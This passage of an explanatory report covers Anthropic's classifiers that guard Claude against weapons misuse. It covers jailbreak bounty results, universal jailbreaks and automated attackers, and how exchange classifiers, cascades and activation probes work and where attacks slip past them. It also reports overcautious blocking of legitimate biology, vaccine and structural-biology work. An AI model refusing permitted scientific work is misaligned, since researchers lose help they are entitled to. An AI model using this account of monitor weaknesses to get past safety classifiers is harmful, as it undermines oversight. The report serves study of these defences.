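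This was probably the version that Anthropic launched with Opus 4, or a closely related one. Anthropic's pre-launch bounty used the ASL-3 classifiers on the same guarded model, the sizes fit the company's description of smaller classifiers, and the system also ran on live traffic. However, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues do not state that the two are identical, and their system's constitution covered the whole CBRN domain, not just biology.

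In its first week in production, the last-generation system refused 0.073% of queries. The chemical-weapons version had added 0.38 percentage points, about five times as much, but that figure was measured per conversation, not per query. WildChat conversations average about two and a half turns. If Claude's traffic is similar and every refusal falls in a different conversation, the last-generation system would have interrupted up to 0.18% of conversations, and the improvement would be closer to twofold. Either way, the refusal rate was far below the prototype's 44%.

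Attackers found 13 high-risk vulnerabilities in about 695,000 queries, or one for every 53,000. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues define a high-risk vulnerability as an attack that gets the model to answer more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. Four of the 13 attacks got answers to all eight questions. Participants estimated that these four took an average of 27 hours of work.

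In 2024, nobody met a similar standard, with ten questions, against the prototype. Attackers met it four times against the last-generation system. The two bounties differed in their questions, rewards and participants, and the later attackers had experience with this kind of guard. Even so, some of the difference very likely came from the classifiers, since Anthropic had made them smaller and had cut refusals to a tiny fraction of their earlier level.

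An average of 27 hours is about half of the 50 that the winners of the public challenge needed, and it suggests that a skilled person could find a universal jailbreak within a working week. Most people with no experience of jailbreaking would presumably take much longer. For 27 hours of work, the top reward of $26,000 comes to over $960 an hour, which is a good incentive to report a jailbreak. With the classifiers in place, people could no longer copy a universal jailbreak from the internet and use it, provided that Anthropic learned of new ones and fixed them in time.

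Requiring half the detail is also a fairly low threshold, and the trial with novices suggests that an answer can contain correct details and still have little practical use. The 13 vulnerabilities probably differed a good deal in how much they could have helped someone.

### Biologists and the false positives

Biologists make up a small part of the traffic, so the 0.073% refusal rate is a poor measure of how often their queries are refused. A classifier blocked 17.9% of GPQA biology questions even before the repair experiment, and that figure better indicates how often they might be refused when they ask about advanced topics. Anthropic acknowledged at launch that the classifiers might still affect some legitimate queries and said it would use customers' feedback to refine them.

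The clearest public complaints are about later models, so they are only indirect evidence about the launch version. Anthropic kept the same kind of protection on Claude Sonnet 4.5. In *Understanding Sonnet 4.5's safety filters*, a help page for users whose messages the classifiers have blocked, Anthropic acknowledges that the filters sometimes flag normal content. It repeats this for programmers in *Understanding Sonnet 4.5's API safety filters*.

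In *Claude Flags Hantavirus Vaccine Questions as Security Risk*, a discussion on the forum Hacker News, one user reported that Claude answered general questions about the virus but flagged the chat when the conversation turned to developing a vaccine. Another said Claude Sonnet 4.6's safety filters paused a chat after they asked for a forecast of hantavirus in the United States. These accounts are unverified, but they fit the pattern in the tests. Vaccine development and epidemic forecasting use much of the same vocabulary as the subjects the classifiers are meant to block.

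Some complaints about blocked biology work concern a different classifier. SC Media's *Anthropic's Opus 4.7 safeguards hinder legitimate use, sparking user complaints* describes more than 30 reports of wrongly flagged work from users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, in April 2026. Some of that work was in computational structural biology, which uses computers to study the shapes of molecules. Those blocks came from a classifier that enforces Anthropic's general usage policy, which covers many subjects besides weapons.

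Anthropic accepted far more false positives with Fable 5 than it had with Opus 4, diverting almost all biology requests to a weaker model at launch. It knew that this would frustrate legitimate biologists, but argued that misuse could be catastrophic and that the rule at least let everyone else use the model.

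## Judging question and answer together at lower cost

The classifiers that guarded Claude in 2025 checked the prompt and the answer separately, so each could miss harm that shows only when the two are read together. In January 2026, Sharma and colleagues published a redesign to close this gap in a follow-up paper led by Hoagy Cunningham and Jerry Wei. Their first fix required more computation, and much of the paper is about reducing that computation.

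The researchers also tested whether jailbreaks reliably make Claude's answers worse. They gave Claude Opus 4 the graduate-level science questions in GPQA Diamond, with and without two attacks of the kind that had beaten the older classifiers. Claude answered 74.2% correctly without an attack, 49% under one attack and 32.3% under the other. Each question has four options, so guessing would give 25%, and the attacks removed about half and about 85% of Claude's advantage over guessing. Because the two attacks differed so much in their effect, the researchers thought attackers could probably find methods that do even less damage.

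### One classifier for the whole exchange

An exchange classifier scores Claude's answer together with the prompt that produced it. It first scores the prompt alone, as an input classifier does. While Claude writes, the classifier processes the new tokens in batches and updates its score for the whole exchange. Like the old output classifier, it reuses its stored results for the earlier text.

For their exchange classifier, Sharma and colleagues took an input classifier fine-tuned from Claude 3.5 Haiku and applied it to whole exchanges without further training. They dropped the output classifier for simplicity, though they could have kept it as an extra layer.

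In a bounty, attackers made about 226,000 queries and found two high-risk vulnerabilities, defined as attacks that get answers to more than five of the eight questions. The number of such vulnerabilities found per query was a little under half that of the last-generation system. One of the two attacks got answers to all eight questions, and the attacker reported spending 100 hours on it. The four such attacks on the last-generation system had taken 27 hours on average.

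The exchange classifier took about 50% more computing to run than the last-generation pair, because a model the size of Haiku now had to follow every answer, where a smaller model had done so before. This increase is larger than one would expect from list prices. If reading the prompt takes the same computing in both systems, following the answer must take at least half as much as reading the prompt. With the average lengths and Haiku prices from the 2025 cost estimate, it would take only 3% as much, or 16% if the answer's tokens were charged at the higher output rate. Either the prompts were much shorter this time, or checking an answer while Claude writes it takes far more computing than one would estimate from list prices.

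### Screening everything with a smaller model

Nearly all traffic is harmless, so running the best classifier on every exchange wastes most of the computation. Sharma and colleagues therefore built a two-stage cascade, in which a small exchange classifier screens all traffic and passes anything suspicious to a larger one. The larger classifier, fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, decides whether to block the exchange. The small one, made from an internal model, takes about a third as much compute to run.

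The small classifier can afford many false alarms, because a false alarm costs some computing and the user never notices it. The researchers set its threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of attacks in their internal collections. At that setting it escalated about 10% of traffic. If the larger classifier costs 1 unit per exchange, the average cost of the cascade is

$$\tfrac{1}{3} + 0.10 \times 1 \approx 0.433$$

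The small classifier accounts for 0.333 of the 0.433 units, or about 77%, matching the share in the paper. The cascade uses about 43% of the compute needed to run the larger classifier on everything.

The researchers report a larger saving, with the cascade using 5.4 times less compute than the original exchange classifier. Most of this came from moving to the newer Haiku model and improving the software, which had already cut the larger classifier's compute by a factor of three. The cascade itself accounts for the remaining factor of about 1.8, compared with 2.3 in the calculation above. The paper's figures are rounded, and escalated exchanges may be longer than average, which would explain the difference.

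In a cascade, an attack that gets past the small classifier never reaches the larger one. If the small classifier escalates 98% of attacks and the larger one blocks 95% of those, the cascade blocks about 93%, slightly less than the larger classifier might have blocked alone. The researchers' bounty showed no sign of a serious loss, since attackers found five high-risk vulnerabilities in about 569,000 queries, almost exactly the rate for the single exchange classifier.

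### Using what Claude has already computed

In the cascade, a separate model still reads every exchange, and this takes most of the computing. But Claude has to process the same exchange anyway in order to answer. At each token, every layer of the model produces activations, the lists of numbers that represent the text so far. Sharma and colleagues trained a linear probe, a very small classifier that reads these activations while Claude runs. For an exchange $x$, the probability of harm after token $t$ is

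$$p(y=1 \mid x_{1:t}) = \sigma(z_t), \qquad z_t = W^{\top}\psi_t + b$$

Here $\psi_t$ is the list of activations from all layers at that token, joined end to end. The probe uses learned weights $W$ and a learned constant $b$ to turn this list into a logit $z_t$ and then a probability. The value head of the 2025 output classifier worked in much the same way, but that classifier first had to run its own language model.

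The researchers use Google's open Gemma 3 models to show how little computation a probe adds. A probe on every layer of the 27-billion-parameter version takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. Running the 4-billion-parameter version as a separate classifier takes about 8 billion per token, roughly 21,000 times as many.

#### Smoothing the score

A single odd token can produce a high logit in an innocent answer. During training, the researchers therefore replaced each logit with the average of the last $M$:

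$$\bar z_t = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{k=0}^{M-1} z_{t-k}$$

They averaged the logits over a window of $M = 16$ tokens. If 15 tokens have a logit of −3 and one has a logit of 6, that one token alone would give a probability of harm above 99%, but the average logit is about −2.4, which gives 8%. An answer with sustained harmful content has many high logits in a row, so it still gets a high score. Windows much shorter or longer than 16 tokens let more attacks through.

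In use, the system keeps a running average that gives recent tokens more weight. It stores only one number between tokens, whereas the sliding window would need to store the last 16.

#### Why a harmless opening should cost nothing

Each training label covers a whole exchange, as with the 2025 output classifier. An ordinary loss therefore penalises the probe for giving a harmless opening a low score when the answer later turns harmful.

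To avoid this, Sharma and colleagues changed how much each position counts:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{t=M}^{T} w_t \cdot \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{BCE}}\big(y, \sigma(\bar z_t)\big), \qquad w_t = \frac{e^{\bar z_t/\tau}}{\sum_{t'=M}^{T} e^{\bar z_{t'}/\tau}}$$

$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{BCE}}$ is the usual penalty for a wrong score, $y$ is the label of the exchange and $T$ is its length. The weights $w_t$ are calculated with a softmax, so they add up to 1. The temperature $\tau$, which the researchers set to 1, controls how strongly the loss concentrates on the highest scores. A very large value would make all positions count equally.

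The table applies the loss to two invented answers, each with 100 scored positions. In the harmful answer, the probe gives the harmless opening a smoothed logit of −3 and the dangerous part a logit of 3, which is what the developers want. In the harmless answer, the probe raises a short false alarm.

| Answer | Smoothed logits | Penalty if all positions count equally | Softmax-weighted penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
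| Harmful, with a harmless opening | 80 at −3, then 20 at 3 | 2.45 | 0.08 |
| Harmless, with a false alarm | 95 at −3, 5 at 3 | 0.20 | 2.91 |

With equal weights, the probe receives a large penalty for handling the harmful answer correctly, nearly all of it from the opening. It receives only a small penalty for the false alarm, because 95 of the 100 positions are right. In a live system, however, the false alarm would stop the answer despite the low scores around it. The softmax weights reflect this by making the penalty large for the false alarm and small for the harmful answer.

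In the researchers' tests, smoothing and softmax weighting each reduced the number of successful attacks, and the two together worked best.

#### How good the probe is

Sharma and colleagues tested a probe on Claude Sonnet 4 with about 7,000 exchanges in which people who hadn't contributed to the training data had tried to get weapons information. When the probe used the activations of all layers, about 1.4% of the attacks succeeded. It did better than the small classifier from the cascade and nearly as well as the larger one, but it did worse with fewer layers. It needed only about a quarter of the training data, and more data didn't improve it.

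The 1.4% may be too low. The researchers counted an attack as stopped if the probe flagged the exchange at any point, even if the user would already have seen something harmful. The attacks also came from a fixed collection, so none were designed to fool the probe. Anthropic argues that attackers can manipulate what Claude writes much more easily than its internal activations, which is plausible, but these attacks can't test that claim.

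The probe also flagged more harmless scientific requests than the separate classifiers did. Researchers in chemistry and biology already had the most trouble with false positives, so letting the probe block requests on its own would probably have made the problem worse.

### The final system

The probe and the separate classifiers tended to make different mistakes. On the attack collection, the probe and the larger classifier agreed less in how they ranked exchanges than the two separate classifiers did. Averaging two scores helps most when their errors differ, and the probe combined with the larger classifier did substantially better than either alone. The researchers chose the weights for each pair on the same data they used to report results, which inflates the combinations' results, though probably not by much for this pair, because equal weights were already close to the best.

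The final system uses the probe as the first stage of a cascade. When the probe's score passes a threshold, a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5 examines the exchange, and the system combines the two logits:

$$z_{\mathrm{final}} = 0.55\, z_{\mathrm{probe}} + 0.45\, z_{\mathrm{classifier}}$$

Either the probe's score or the classifier's can change the outcome. Suppose the probe gives a student's question about enzyme kinetics a logit of 2, which means an 88% probability of harm. If the classifier gives it −3, the combined logit is −0.25, or 44%. If the classifier also rates it as likely harmful, with a logit of 1, the combined logit is 1.55, or 82%.

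From 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026, Sharma and colleagues tested the system on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic in a shadow deployment, in which a new system normally scores real conversations without affecting them. The probe escalated about 5.5% of the traffic to the second stage, and the system flagged 0.05% of all traffic, so the second stage cleared more than 99% of what it received.

The share of exchanges escalated to the larger classifier also explains the saving. The probe uses almost no compute, so the average exchange takes about 5.5% of the compute of a full run of the larger classifier, compared with 43.3% in the earlier cascade. That is a reduction by a factor of 7.9, which the paper reports as roughly 8.

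The table compares the four systems. Vulnerability rates are per million queries sent by attackers. The 95% intervals were added for this report and assume that vulnerabilities turn up independently at a constant rate.

| System | Guarded model | Computing cost (last generation = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities | Rate per million queries (95% interval) | Traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
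| Last generation | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100 | 13 in 695,000 queries | 18.7 (10 to 32) | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | Claude Opus 4 | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 8.8 (1 to 32) | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | Claude Opus 4 | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 8.8 (3 to 21) | 0.036% |
| Final system | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 5.1 (0.1 to 28) | 0.050% |

Anthropic measured its announced 87% drop in refusals from the January 2025 system's 0.38 percentage points. The last-generation system had already reduced refusals to 0.073%. The final system's rate of 0.05% was higher than that of either earlier exchange-based system, perhaps because of the probe's trouble with harmless science. That rate covers everything the system flagged, including any real attacks, so the system would probably refuse a slightly smaller share of harmless queries.

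Anthropic also states that the final system would add roughly 1% to the compute used by Claude Opus 4. If that is 3.5% of what the last-generation system would have added, the last-generation overhead on Opus 4 was about 29%, or between 14% and 43% allowing for rounding. When Anthropic called the overhead "moderate" in May 2025, an outside commenter had estimated it at 4% to 10%. Either the 1% is an overestimate, or the classifiers launched with Opus 4 used much more compute than that commenter thought.

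### How much more robust is it?

The final system used less than one-fortieth of the computation that the exchange classifier did, a difference far too large to be measurement error. The improvement in robustness is much less certain, because it is based on small counts (13, 2, 5 and 1) and the intervals overlap widely.

Attackers found 13 high-risk vulnerabilities in the last-generation system and one in the final system, which received about 22% of the queries sent to the two. If both were equally easy to break, the final system would have one vulnerability or none by chance about 15% of the time. Pooling the three newer systems, which all judge prompt and answer together, makes the evidence a little stronger. They had eight vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the last generation. A difference at least this large in the same direction would occur by chance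 about 4% or 5% of the time. Judging prompt and answer together therefore probably helps, but these counts can't show which newer system is most robust.

The conditions also changed between bounties. Starting with the cascade, Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions and gave participants sample questions with their grading rubrics. It raised the top reward to $35,000, paid extra for answers with at least 75% of an unguarded model's detail, and paid less for attacks that worked on only a few questions. The sample rubrics probably made passing answers easier to produce. But participants also no longer had to spend credits on queries, and extra failed queries lower the measured rate. Participants sent the final system 198,000 queries in an estimated 1,736 hours, nearly two a minute, so many must have been quick variations.

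Sharma and colleagues also point out that the one vulnerability in the final system took 30 hours to find, longer than the quickest find took in any other system. But the quickest of 13 finds would tend to be faster than a single find even if the systems were equally hard to break.

No bounty participant found an attack on the cascade that got answers to all eight questions in detail comparable to an unguarded model's. Specialists working outside the bounty did find universal jailbreaks for it, although they needed substantial effort and automated tools. A bounty that turns up no universal jailbreak is therefore weak evidence that none exists. The paper reports these specialists' jailbreaks only for the cascade, and nobody had found one for the final system when Anthropic announced it.

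### What guards Claude in 2026

According to the January 2026 paper, the final system was protecting Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic's February 2026 *Risk Report* describes the safeguards on Claude Opus 4.6 in more general terms, as real-time guards based on constitutional classifiers. Anthropic had changed them repeatedly since May 2025 to make them cheaper and more robust, and it generally ran a dedicated bounty before a significant change.

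Anthropic's *System Card* (1 September 2026) covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, the same model with different safeguards. Anthropic judged that the model could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon. It released Fable 5.1 to the public with the same biological safeguards as Fable 5. Vetted people and organisations can use Mythos 5.1, which has looser restrictions.

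According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, the company's generally released models now also have real-time classifiers on inputs and outputs that block prohibited cyber activity, such as writing malware. Anthropic gave Fable 5's cyber classifiers a larger safety margin than those of other models, so they block more borderline requests. Fable 5.1's classifiers produce fewer false positives than Fable 5's did at launch, but are still more likely to intervene than Claude Opus 5's. The blogger thezvi writes in *Claude Opus 5* that Opus 5's classifiers make 85% fewer interventions than Fable's.

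The 0.05% refusal rate from Sonnet 4.5 therefore doesn't apply to the Fable models, especially for biologists. Fable 5 at first diverted almost all of their requests to a weaker model.

#### Jailbreaks since May 2025

As of February 2026, Anthropic knew of no universal jailbreak for these classifiers that had become easy to find through an internet search since May 2025. By this measure, the classifiers did better than Anthropic had predicted at the launch of Opus 4, when it estimated that such a jailbreak could be available on up to 10% to 20% of days, or roughly 27 to 54 days over those nine months.

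Anthropic took longer than it had hoped to fix jailbreaks that bounty participants and outside testers had found privately, and it was still working on the most recent one. It had also given less priority to offline monitoring of past conversations, part of its original plan for noticing attacks, because the results had not been useful enough to act on. The bounty continued with eight biology questions, a top reward of $45,000 and more than 100 active participants a month.

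According to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI*, testers from the two government institutes found a universal jailbreak serious enough that the company restructured its safeguards.

Anthropic has since automated much of this testing. An update to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, dated 19 October 2026, compares an automated attacker with human participants in bounties held between April and September. The comparison paired each of eight questions with three generations of production classifiers for biological weapons, for 24 pairs in total. The automated attacker beat the best human submission in 23 pairs and equalled it in the other. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties had run for weeks or months.

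Anthropic can use such a system to find weaknesses before outsiders do and to generate training examples. The result also means that a well-equipped attacker could get more past these classifiers than human bounties had shown. The update gives no scores, so the best human submissions may have been poor and the automated ones only slightly better. It also compares results question by question, so it is unclear whether any single strategy worked on all eight.

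#### Traffic without classifiers

Anthropic has agreed to let some people use Claude without the classifiers. By February 2026, it allowed one large life-sciences company up to 10,000 exemptions and had exempted a few hundred other users. Anthropic's product for American government users with security clearances doesn't require the classifiers. Since November 2025, Anthropic has exempted individual employees who need it at large organisations, rather than whole organisations.

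Anthropic disclosed in August 2026 that its biological classifiers had mistakenly not run from May 2025 to April 2026 on its human-feedback platforms, where contractors converse with Claude and rate its answers. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that about 50,000 people had access. A setting meant for internal use had turned off the blocking and the logging, so nobody reviewed the traffic at the time.

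Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 search the conversations for harmful biology. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high-risk, including 757 from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from deliberate red-teaming. Staff read the remaining 62 and a sample of the red-teaming transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic still raised its assessment of the risk its models had posed in February from "very low" to "low", and said the discovery made other unknown gaps of this kind more likely.
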